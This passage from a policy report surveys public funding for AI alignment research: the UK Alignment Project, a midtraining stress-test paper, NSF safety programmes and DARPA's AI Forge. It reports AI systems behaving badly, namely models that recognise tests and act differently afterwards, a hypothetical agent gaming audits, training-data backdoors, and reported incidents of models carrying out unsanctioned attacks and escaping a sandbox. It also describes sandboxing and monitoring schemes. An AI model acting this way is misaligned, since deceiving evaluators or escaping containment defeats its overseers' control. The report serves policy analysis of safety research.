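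| Energy Conserving Descent | Silverstein and Ganguli (Stanford) | United States | Machine learning |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | United States | Learning theory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari (Stanford) | United States | Statistics |
| Test awareness | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute) | Germany | Machine learning |
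| Two projects on trustworthy and secure AI | Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang (Amii) | Canada | Aim too general to sort |

Four of the eight are American, three are Canadian and one is German. The American projects have seven named researchers at three leading universities. These country counts are minimums and a poor guide to each country's share of the 60, because AISI chose three of the projects to show the fund's range and the others come from institutions that publicised their success. The Canadian total is at least four, since CIFAR committed its money to four Canadian projects, and the American total is very likely higher than four.

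The Tübingen grant pays for five researchers to work full time for two years. The ELLIS Institute says the money comes from DSIT, so AISI evidently let at least one project it funds directly run longer than the four to six months it had recommended. The subject also matters for much of the other research on the list, because a model that can recognise a test can behave well during it and badly afterwards, as the invoice agent could when it knew which invoices the company would audit.

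### Results so far

Little has come out of the funded projects yet. UK AISI's *Blog* has posts up to late October 2026, but none about the Alignment Project since the announcement of the awards in February. This isn't surprising, since the projects had been under way for less than a year and some will last for two.

The fund has supported at least one paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team work at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. The paper examines alignment midtraining, a technique for teaching a model principles before teaching it how to behave as an assistant. Developers train the model on many documents about the facts, rules or motives that should guide it. They can't demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation, so they hope the model will absorb the principles and apply them to new cases.

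The team invented a world in which a model decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. They gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The team then trained each model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which was right.

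When the two motives later favoured different ships, the models trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. But when the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones favouring the opposite motive, the figures fell to 13% and 46%. Fewer than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of contrary examples caused this drop, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. These results are for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model the team tested, but smaller models were also sensitive to contrary examples.

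In conversation, the models that had switched to pursuing profit still endorsed the charter about as often as the models that followed it. A developer who checked a model only by talking to it would have missed the change.

In another experiment the team gave the models examples of five of the seven rules and tested them on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated documents. In a smaller model, the figure rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank further when the team removed demonstrations of the two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions. This weakens the case for the technique, because its main attraction is that it might teach behaviour that developers can't demonstrate.

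Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence doesn't justify confidence that midtraining can overcome the core difficulties of aligning powerful systems. They acknowledge that AI companies may privately use better methods. Their setting was also artificial, and they deliberately kept the later training short. Still, the experiments directly tested an alignment technique, and the result was negative. That is slight evidence that the fund, whose donors include AI companies, doesn't support only research that makes those companies' methods look good.

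### Is it really alignment research?

One objection to the fund is that much of its list is ordinary mathematics or machine learning labelled "alignment". *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". The rules leave room for such work, since proposals must fit the fund's objectives but AISI only "particularly" welcomes those that address its listed priorities. It also encouraged people unsure whether their work was in scope to apply.

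A project is probably alignment research if someone with no interest in misalignment would not want it. Van Roy's project clearly qualifies despite its abstract title, because it studies how training produces a misaligned system that could cause a catastrophe. The work on test awareness and Scientist AI qualifies too. Mechanism design is an old branch of economics, but the part about erasing an agent's memory would make little sense without AI systems that might exploit what they remember.

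(Mis)aligned Preferences overlaps more with commercial research, since any company that wants its assistant to please customers needs to know what data reveals their preferences. But the project's focus on *honest* preferences could help with systems that learn to tell people what they want to hear.

ECD is the hardest case to defend, because every AI developer would like an optimiser that trains models faster and better, whatever its views on alignment. If the optimiser works but the steering doesn't, the fund will have helped to make AI more capable without making it safer. But experiments by Baines and colleagues show that the underlying problem is real. They trained models on examples that fitted two motives equally well, and a tiny change in the data decided which motive the models learned. A way to predict and influence that outcome would be valuable.

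AISI has a serious argument for funding such a wide range of work. Its alignment team wants existing fields to take on parts of the problem. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* explains that the team finds those parts by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and looking for the gaps. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* adds that the fund deliberately favours areas that the AI safety community underrates, and a public fund would add less if it paid only for what that community already does.

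Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, also defend theory on its merits. In statements published by the UK AI Security Institute, they argue for provable guarantees of alignment. Lincoln's reason is that a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". An agent that processes invoices could pass a thousand tests and still have learned in training to cheat in a case nobody tested. A proof would cover every case within its assumptions.

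A theorem that assumes perfectly rational debaters may not hold for the neural networks that companies use, and solving a well-defined problem in complexity theory helps only if someone can use the answer in a safety case. That takes time, and there may not be much of it. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Work on monitoring and restricting such systems could be useful now, whereas a new theory of incentives may take years to reach a developer.

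Judging by the awards described so far, the objection has some force against individual grants but little against the fund as a whole. A small fund can reasonably spend part of its money on long shots that companies would neglect. AISI could justify the fund better by stating which gap in a safety case each project is supposed to fill. The final report on ECD should show whether the Stanford researchers steered a model towards an aligned solution or only trained it faster.

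## US federal research money before AI Forge

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a week before AISI opened the Alignment Project. About half a page of the 23-page plan concerns research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) later based AI Forge on that half page. The plan provided no money for this research, but NSF had been funding related work since 2023.

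### What the White House recommended

Under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends three actions:

- DARPA should lead a technology development programme on interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.
- The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research, should give priority to fundamental advances in the same subjects. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to lead the writing of it.
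- The departments of defence, energy and homeland security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should organise a hackathon. American academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

The White House gave only DARPA a clear role. CAISI and NSF are to collaborate, but it did not specify what either should contribute, how much the programme should cost or when it should start.

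The White House gave military usefulness as the reason. Engineers know roughly how language models work but often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so they can't easily predict what it will do next. This makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. The White House argued that solving these problems would let the country use AI to its "fullest potential" in such work. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives the same reason for the DARPA programme.

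The word "misalignment" never appears in the plan, and "alignment" appears only in senses other than the one AI researchers use. The White House wanted CAISI to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. It also wanted to align spending on job training with employers' needs, and allies' export controls with American ones.

The missing word matters less than it might seem, because a good tool for examining a model works regardless of why someone uses it. An engineer who can see why an AI agent approved an invoice can find an ordinary bug or discover that the agent has learned to approve everything. Control measures are by definition useful against misalignment.

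The stated reason matters more, because a programme that aims only at predictable systems could count a misaligned agent as a success. For example, an agent that approves every invoice to raise its score is perfectly predictable but still misaligned. The three subjects also don't obviously include research on how training gives a system the wrong aims, which the Alignment Project funds.

"AI control" is the most ambiguous of these terms, since the White House did not define it. It could mean stopping a system from acting against its operators, or just making it respond properly to commands. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing, described control as ensuring that AI systems "remain in human control", which is close to preventing loss of control. It described robustness as withstanding attacks "from adversaries such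 as China".

In the plan's introduction, the White House also promised to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", a phrase broad enough to include almost anything. The section on testing advanced models is more specific. It lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and new security vulnerabilities, but not loss of control.

### Why a recommendation is not money

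McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals". Agencies could ignore these goals without breaking any rule, and they received no money because of them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, marks the plan as "enacted" on the day of publication, but the plan is not a law.

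Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, on the day the plan was published, that its value would depend on executive orders and on what the agencies did. The President issued three executive orders on AI that day, which according to the House Science Committee covered "woke" AI in government, exports of American AI technology and permits for data centres. None concerned interpretability, control or robustness, so the plan's recommendation on those subjects depended entirely on the agencies.

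If NSF had read the plan and decided to spend $10 million a year on a new interpretability programme, the usual first step would have been the President's budget request, in which the administration tells Congress how much it wants each agency to spend in the next fiscal year. By July 2025 NSF had already written its request for fiscal 2026, which referred to the AI Action Plan as still in development. The first request that could include the new programme was therefore the one for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

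Congress can then vote the money, vote a different sum or leave the programme out. Money that Congress votes for a stated purpose in a fiscal year is called an appropriation. An authorisation allows or creates a programme but doesn't fund it. For example, the CREATE AI Act would formally establish the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. The House Science Committee passed the bill in 2024, and members reintroduced it in 2025. Even if it became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

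Congress votes most of NSF's research money in one large account and leaves the agency to divide much of it. NSF could therefore start the interpretability programme faster by spending less on something else, which needs no separate vote. This discretion makes it hard to tell from an appropriations act how much the government will spend on a narrow subject.

Once NSF has the money, it publishes a solicitation setting out the subject, the sums on offer, who can apply and the deadline. Outside experts review the applications, then NSF chooses among them and makes awards to universities. A solicitation doesn't guarantee funding, because NSF usually makes the awards "subject to the availability of funds". The agency may also pay a large award in instalments, so the sum in the press release can be well above what it has committed so far.

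By January 2026, some of the plan's other recommendations had reached the later stages. The House Science Committee reported an NSF funding opportunity of up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with AI, and a project to build open AI models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chip company Nvidia. The committee gave no sum for interpretability, control and robustness. For the new strategic plan, it cited only a request for public comments from April 2025, three months before the AI Action Plan came out.

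### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023

The closest thing to an earlier federal alignment programme was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF opened on 27 February 2023 under the Biden administration. A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, from a chatbot to a self-driving car. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) solicitation offered $20 million over two fiscal years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply.

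NSF ran the programme with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. If the programme's $20 million budget includes that grant, private donors supplied a quarter of it. Staff of the two partners could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid.

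The NSF solicitation described misalignment without using the word. Its examples of undesirable behaviour include a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes the invoice agent well. NSF wanted better ways of monitoring systems after deployment. It also allowed for interpretability, or methods of "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting" a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

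NSF would not consider research on securing systems against adversaries, although adversarial robustness is one of the three subjects in the 2025 plan. It also excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better performance. That rule would at least have made the eligibility of Energy Conserving Descent, the Alignment Project's award for a new training method, doubtful.

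The first awards came on 31 October 2023, NSF (2023) announced, eight months after the solicitation. They were worth $10.9 million in total. NSF listed 11 projects, so the average was just under $1 million. Most concerned machines that move or control things:

- A Princeton team set out to build a supervisor that continuously monitors a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe.
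- Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to put self-driving software through rare but realistic situations, find the ones that make it fail and then improve it.
- Virginia Tech and Berkeley studied how AI in power systems copes with rare events.
- A Harvard team took on generative AI such as ChatGPT. It aimed for mathematical assurance that a system will not stray from its intended behaviour, with checks and fail-safes around it.
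- UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on what a model generates.

Only the last two of these are clearly about the kind of model that now worries alignment researchers. Although interpretability was in scope, none of the 11 summaries describes an interpretability project. This is partly because ChatGPT was only three months old when NSF published the solicitation, and the academics already working on safe learning systems mostly studied robots and vehicles. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a grant that pays for tests on small-scale autonomous racing cars.

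Still, the Princeton project illustrates why the robotics work may be relevant. The basic design in AI control is a supervisor that watches an untrusted system and can override it, whether the system drives a car or pays invoices. Transferring the design from cars to payments is hard because a collision can be defined in physical terms, but there is no equally clear test for a dishonest payment.

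NSF had planned another $10 million for the second round, which had a deadline of 16 January 2024. CPS-VO, an online community for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, lists a project under the programme's label that was not among the first 11, so it probably came from the second round. The project combines two approaches to machine learning, one with an explicit model of the environment and one without.

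NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme had no third round. Its solicitation covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024, so the programme ended as planned rather than being cancelled. NSF now lists it as "Archived" on the programme page and names no successor there. The four-year projects from the first round can run until about the end of 2027.

### Money for looking inside models

NSF's largest commitment to interpretability is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research platform at Northeastern University in Boston. Few university departments have both a large model's weights and the hardware to run it, a problem the platform addresses.

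The Fabric is meant to let researchers across the country run large language models on a shared system and see the calculations inside them. A team studying the invoice agent's model, for instance, could record its internal calculations as it reads a fraudulent invoice, while a commercial chatbot would give the team only the final answer. When NSF announced the grant, it described this ability as "currently unavailable in academia". Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) introduced the project, led by computer scientist David Bau, on 2 May 2024.

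NSF put the grant at $9 million but committed the money to the university in stages. According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, NSF's computing infrastructure office signed a four-year agreement in May 2024 and at first committed $1.6 million. By October 2025 it had raised the commitment to $6.2 million, leaving almost a third of the announced sum uncommitted with more than two years remaining.

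The project has so far survived the change of administration. NSF's undated fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation*, which was online in May 2026, still lists the Fabric as part of the agency's national AI infrastructure.

NSF also funds interpretability research through ordinary grants outside any safety programme. George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) describes a five-year award of $674,100 to Ziyu Yao, an assistant professor of computer science. Yao will develop methods for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps a model goes through to produce an answer. CAREER supports early-career academics in any field NSF funds, so a list of AI safety programmes would not include her award. There are very likely others like it.

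### TRAILS and the earlier DARPA programmes

NSF's biggest investments in AI are the National AI Research Institutes, networks of universities that each work on one theme. Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new national AI research institutes* reported a $140 million round for seven institutes in 2023, whose themes included ethical and trustworthy AI. The University of Maryland leads one of the seven, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which received $20 million from NSF and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

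"Trustworthy" has a broad meaning here. TRAILS focuses largely on ethics, human rights, and giving people affected by AI a say in its design. A system could meet all of those goals and still resist being shut down. TRAILS belongs in a history of federal work on AI risks, but I would count little of its money as alignment funding.

DARPA had worked on two of the plan's three subjects long before 2025. From 2017 to 2021 it ran Explainable AI, a programme to develop systems whose decisions users could understand. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a programme on defences against doctored inputs, such as a sticker that makes a car's vision system misread a stop sign. DARPA designed both programmes before large language models became widespread.

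Neither programme was about AI control, so of the three subjects in the 2025 recommendation, control was the newest for DARPA. It is also the only one based on the assumption that the AI system itself may be the problem.

### How this compares with NSF's total

NSF says on its AI page that it invests "over $700 million each year". The page is now titled *Super Intelligence*, in line with the September 2026 executive order. The table gives rough annual figures for the NSF awards above, calculated by dividing each award's total evenly over its term.

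| Award or programme | Total | Per year | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | $10 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024 | Closed to applications; some projects can run until about the end of 2027 |
| TRAILS, with NIST | $20 million | About $4 million | Due to run until about 2028 |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | About $2.3 million | Due to run until 2028 |
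| Yao's CAREER award | $674,100 | About $135,000 | Began in 2026 |

The first three overlapped in 2024, when they totaled about $16 million a year, or 2.3% of $700 million. Without Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the remaining three total about $6.4 million, or less than 1%.

These percentages are rough. They leave out interpretability work under ordinary grants, which could be substantial, but they include all of TRAILS and the self-driving car work, along with money from NIST and Open Philanthropy. A strict count of NSF's own spending on misalignment in these programmes would be much lower.

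The $700 million figure is imprecise. In its budget documents, NSF put its AI spending at $635.65 million for fiscal 2024 and warned that even this amount may overlap with other topics. The agency was already using "over $700 million" in May 2024, when Virginia Commonwealth University copied the page's list of what the money paid for. That list had six items, including "Trustworthy and ethical AI." The current list has five and no longer has a separate item for trustworthiness, though NSF still promises to study the economic and social effects of AI.

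NSF's priorities are clearer from its largest announcement after the AI Action Plan. In the last week of July 2025, the agency awarded $100 million to five AI institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners, and presented the awards as in line with the plan.

| Institute | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Materials Institute | Cornell | Discovering materials for energy, sustainability and quantum technology |
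| Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning | University of Texas at Austin | Generative AI, including protein engineering and medical imaging |
| Institute for Student AI-Teaming | University of Colorado Boulder | AI that helps groups of students learn together |
| Molecule Maker Lab Institute | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Designing drugs, catalysts and other molecules |
| AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA) | Brown | Assistants that are safer, more effective and better at adapting to users |
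| AI Institutes Virtual Organization | University of California, Davis | Coordinating the whole network |

Only the Brown institute, which is unrelated to the British funding agency ARIA, has safety in its description. The Texas institute plans to make models more reliable, mainly for use in health care. None of the six has interpretability, control or adversarial robustness as its main subject, though the White House had recommended research on all three only days before. NSF must have chosen the winners well before then, so the awards can't be a response to that recommendation.

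NSF's promises for the following weeks are fairer evidence. Brian Stone, who was running the agency at the time, welcomed the plan and announced a series of initiatives in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*. *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025), a report for the American Institute of Physics, lists them as the next phase of the National AI Research Resource, the new institutes, testbeds for evaluating AI systems, and a partnership on language models for science. The testbeds could help with safety research. Otherwise NSF took up the parts of the plan about computing, science and education, and left interpretability and control to DARPA, which the White House had asked to lead.

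### The fiscal 2026 budget

Just before it published the plan, the administration requested $655.23 million for AI at NSF in fiscal 2026, 3% more than in fiscal 2024. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in NSF's budget request included "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" in a long list of subjects, but set no sum aside for explainability. It did not mention alignment or AI safety.

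The administration's proposal would have slightly raised NSF's total AI funding but cut it in the computer science directorate, which ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and matters most for alignment research. The directorate's AI funding would have fallen 17%, from $342.18 million to $284.54 million. AI funding would have risen from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from about $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. The administration wanted NSF to spend more on using AI in other sciences and less on AI within computer science. Research on how models work internally would have had to compete for the smaller computer science budget.

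All this was part of a request to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Zhang reported that the directorates due to receive more AI funding would lose 40% to 75% of their overall budgets. In *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, a set of Brookings Institution commentaries, Korpan accused the administration of "gutting the very agency it relies on" to carry out the plan. He listed trustworthy and interpretable AI among the tasks NSF was supposed to take on with a smaller budget.

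Korpan's complaint is strongest for computing resources and university research, where the White House depended heavily on NSF. It applies less to the interpretability programme, which DARPA was to lead from the defence budget. But many of the researchers DARPA would need are trained in university departments that rely on NSF grants, so a deep cut to NSF would eventually have hurt that programme too.

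In January 2026 Congress rejected the proposed cut and gave NSF about $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, more than twice the $3.9 billion the administration had requested and only slightly less than the year before. This protected the general grants that pay for work like Yao's, but it did not create a programme for alignment or interpretability. NSF remained free to decide how much of its research account went to either.

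## AI Forge: the DARPA and NSF programme of 2026

AI Forge is meant to pay American universities for year-long research projects on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA and NSF announced it on 1 June 2026, a little over ten months after the White House recommended such a programme.

AI Forge works as a repeating competition. Government agencies and AI companies agree on a list of research problems, and universities register their interest and compete for projects on them. A forum of government, industry and university representatives funds and manages the winning projects, and a non-profit handles the administration. The agencies revisit the list every six months.

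### Agreeing on the problems

The first list came out of a January 2026 workshop where eight "frontier" AI companies, meaning developers of the most capable models, met the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting report, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), usually called *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*, also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the AI Action Plan. DARPA doesn't name the eight companies or mention any university researchers at the workshop, although university researchers will do the work.

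DARPA sorts the problems into three "thrusts" of five challenges each. The table puts them in plainer words.

| Interpretability | AI control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the internal causes of a model's decisions | Building models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask a person | Withstanding poisoned training data |
| Tracing failures that develop over many steps, without access to the model's insides | Recording where every part of an AI system came from | Defending against attackers who adapt as they go |
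| Producing explanations automatically | Containing AI agents in secure sandboxes | Keeping a group of agents working when an attacker has subverted some of them |
| Auditing how agents set goals, plan and use tools | Correcting agents while they work | Protecting systems that keep learning after deployment |
| Checking AI-generated science that exceeds human expertise | Designing tests that predict how agents will behave in use | Measuring robustness credibly |

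The first interpretability challenge is to distinguish cause from correlation. Suppose an engineer finds a signal inside the invoice agent's model that is strong whenever the agent approves a familiar supplier's bill. The signal might cause the approval or merely accompany it. To find out, she can suppress the signal, run the same invoice again and see whether the decision changes. DARPA writes that academics have laid the foundations for this kind of work, and it wants methods robust enough for an operator to predict what a model will do under stress.

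Another challenge is to automate the explanations, because experts can't examine every model by hand. An automated system may produce fluent explanations that don't match what the model did, and operators may believe them. DARPA therefore wants continuous checks on the explanations to keep them from becoming "a vector for deception".

The last interpretability challenge concerns AI systems whose scientific results are too advanced for human experts to judge, which is hardly an interpretability problem. DARPA names scalable oversight among the methods it wants, and AISI hopes to address the same problem with debate.

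### Control and robustness

The first control challenge concerns two kinds of what DARPA calls "failures of intent". One is goal misspecification, which led the invoice agent to approve everything. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns something that works in training but fails in a new situation. An agent trained only on honest suppliers might learn to trust any supplier it knows, and then pay a familiar one that has started to overcharge. DARPA wants models that recognise when a situation is beyond their ability and stop to ask for guidance, along with tests that show they do so.

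The sandboxing challenge assumes that this has failed. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. DARPA applies the "zero-trust" principle from computer security, under which nothing gets access merely because it is inside the system. It gives "internal misalignment" as a basic reason not to trust the agent.

Checking everything an agent does would be safe but slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking one day's actions takes about 167 hours. DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions. If those are 1% of actions, the advance checks take 100 minutes, and a company can monitor the other 9,900 actions afterwards or audit a random sample. Deciding which actions are high-stakes is hard, because a misaligned agent could do a lot of damage through many small steps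 that each look harmless.

DARPA also wants better tests, because capable agents can learn to recognise the existing ones. It proposes interfering with the agent during the test, for instance by changing the conditions without warning, and probing for deception and "goal drift", where an agent's aims change over a long task.

The robustness challenges all involve an attacker. In data poisoning, someone plants files in a model's training data. The model might then process invoices normally but approve any that contain a certain phrase. DARPA warns that a small, constant number of files can be enough, even as the training data grows. Nobody can inspect everything in a collection taken from the internet, so DARPA wants ways to limit the influence of any one part of the data, and tests that reveal such a backdoor even if the planted files are never found.

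Its treatment of continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, is more debatable. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to protect such systems from people who feed them bad data. The challenge as written is almost entirely about these attackers. But a system that keeps changing could also drift away from its operators' aims without an attacker, and every change weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

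### The case for public money

DARPA says the government should fund this research because these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies neglect them. Military systems may have to act in life-or-death situations, work faster than people can supervise, and pass strict certification. Public money would pay for the early, risky research, and companies could invest once it looked promising.

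This is convincing for work on agents that can handle material at several levels of secrecy without leaking any of it, since few commercial customers need them. It is less convincing for sandboxes and defences against hidden instructions, which any company selling AI agents needs.

Aaron Dorshow, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a better argument in ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*. He calls the science of making AI dependable a "collective good" that the market won't supply fast enough. Companies compete to build more capable models, the returns on research into dependability are uncertain, and a method that worked would also help rivals who had paid nothing towards it.

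Dorshow's example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI announced that models it was testing in a supposedly sealed environment had broken out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep the models contained, so the failure suggests that a commercial motive does not always produce enough research. This supports Dorshow's argument more than DARPA's. He reads AI Forge as a sign that the administration understands the problem, and asks Congress to set up and fund further programmes.

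### How much of the list is about misalignment

In its announcement, NSF described one aim of the control research as "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", a phrase it took from the report. The report, in which DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", uses the term more broadly than keeping a possibly misaligned system within bounds. Its definition is close to one of alignment. A year before the announcement, the commerce secretary had given CAISI its new name and mandate without mentioning human control over future AI systems.

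Four of the five control challenges are clearly about misalignment: steerable models, sandboxes, correction during use, and tests that agents can't game. The fifth, on where components come from, is mostly about tracing ordinary errors, although DARPA also mentions misalignments that spread between components. The five robustness challenges are about attacks. The interpretability challenges would help an engineer understand almost any failure. So about a quarter of the list is mainly about misalignment and a third is mainly about attacks. The rest could help with misalignment, attacks or ordinary reliability.

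That is much more than the AI Action Plan required, since the White House had not defined "control". *Critical AI Challenges for National Security* explains, in fairly standard terms, how training can give a system the wrong aims and why its operators shouldn't trust it.

However, none of the 15 challenges addresses systems that resist being shut down, or people gradually handing over so many decisions that they can't take them back. NSF also describes the research as laying only the "groundwork" for controlling future systems, while producing tools for current ones.

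The military setting adds a further difficulty, because DARPA wants sandboxes that contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness" and interventions that correct it without disrupting fast-moving operations. Some good safety measures slow a system down, such as making it wait for a person. Researchers who have to avoid such delays may reject the most dependable methods, or they may find faster ones that commercial developers would adopt too.

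People in the alignment field have welcomed the programme. A post on LessWrong, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, called it "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use. This path into use is probably the programme's clearest advantage over an ordinary academic grant, because the agencies that would use the results helped choose the problems.

### From registration to award

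DARPA first asked universities to respond to a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), by 22 June 2026. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, authorised by its vice-president for research or someone of similar rank. DARPA asked each university to describe its relevant research record and computing facilities, and to rank the three thrusts by interest. It also asked whether the university could support classified work, and whether it had ever completed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection.

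Nearly 130 universities responded, according to DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*. In late August, GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website, listed 129 participating institutions in its *About AI Forge*. The list included MIT, Yale, Berkeley and Northeastern. Stanford was absent, although its researchers hold at least three Alignment Project awards, but its staff could still join a project led by another university.

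To compete for a project, a university submits an abstract of up to five pages on a single challenge. Teams that pass the first round present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", in person or online. The winners negotiate a subcontract, have 12 months to do the research, and then demonstrate the results. A losing team can revise its idea and resubmit it in a later cycle if it fits that cycle's challenges.

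Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle. Carnegie Mellon, which has one of the largest groups of AI researchers in the country, is limited to one, as is Capitol Technology University. The limit spreads opportunities among universities, but the second-best idea at a strong university may be better than the best idea at another. Researchers can co-lead any number of other universities' abstracts, so the rule is less restrictive than it appears.

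Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. A professor on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, can be the technical lead but not the principal investigator. Foreign participants, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories can't take part, and companies can join only as partners of a university.

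Universities are expected to release what they make under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and adapt the code. A British researcher who couldn't join a project could therefore still use a monitoring tool it produced.

Twelve months is very little time for problems this fundamental. DARPA describes the causal interpretability challenge as an attempt to establish "a broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", which no team will do in a year. A team could more realistically test one method on one large model. The project leader must spend at least 20% of their working time on the project throughout, which rules out senior academics who lend their name and leave the work to others.

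### Who does what

| Participant | Contribution and powers |
|---|---|
| DARPA | Developed the programme with NSF, supplies its programme manager, Matthew Marge, and ran the registration |
| NSF | Joint developer; helped to guide the list |
| CAISI | Helped to guide the list and works in "close collaboration" with the other two; no separate task published |
| AI companies | Helped to agree on the list; expected to bring models, computing power and expertise |
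| Intelligence and defence agencies | Helped to agree on the list, supply problems from their own work and sponsor the forum |
| Riverside Research | Administers the forum: issues calls, passes on submissions and negotiates contracts |
| Governing Council | Chooses who pitches and who wins |

Erwin Gianchandani spoke for NSF at the launch. He runs its directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which aims to speed up new technologies and make the country more competitive. NSF's earlier safety programme came from its computer science directorate.

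The Governing Council has the most power over individual projects, but GovSignals doesn't name the council's members. It does list 13 government sponsors. All but NSF and CAISI belong to the defence department or the intelligence agencies, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. If the council's membership reflects that list, it will probably decide most close cases based on military needs.

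The companies may also influence the projects. NSF said in June that the forum, which includes industry members, would "fund, guide and manage" them. DARPA told universities that once companies had joined, their representatives could review the universities' responses to the request for information. As with the Alignment Project, it is unclear whether a company can vote on research that might embarrass it.

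No AI company appeared among the forum's participants in late August. In October DARPA was still explaining on its website what companies would gain: credibility in national security, a part in shaping how the government verifies AI systems, and the "brainpower" of university researchers. AI Forge differs most from an ordinary grant programme in expecting companies to provide access to their best models and enough computing power to study them. That is a much larger contribution than attending a workshop, and it will remain a plan until companies commit to it.

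### The money

DARPA expects to make several awards a year, for projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million "or higher". The first competition capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Teams had to estimate their computing needs separately and exclude cloud costs from the main total, so a project's real value could exceed the cap. The exclusion matters a lot in interpretability, where running experiments on a large model can cost as much as employing the people who design them.

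The only published total budget for AI Forge comes from the Department of War (the administration's name for the defence department), which lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" in a press release among the subjects of a new cooperation agreement with NSF. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced the release in *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*. DARPA gives no total on its website, and NSF gave none in its announcement.

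The department doesn't say whether the $40 million covers one year or the whole life of the programme, whether it includes computing and Riverside Research's costs, or how it is divided between DARPA and NSF. It describes AI Forge as an "area of joint interest" under an agreement whose activities depend on each agency's available resources, so the figure is better read as a plan than as money already committed.

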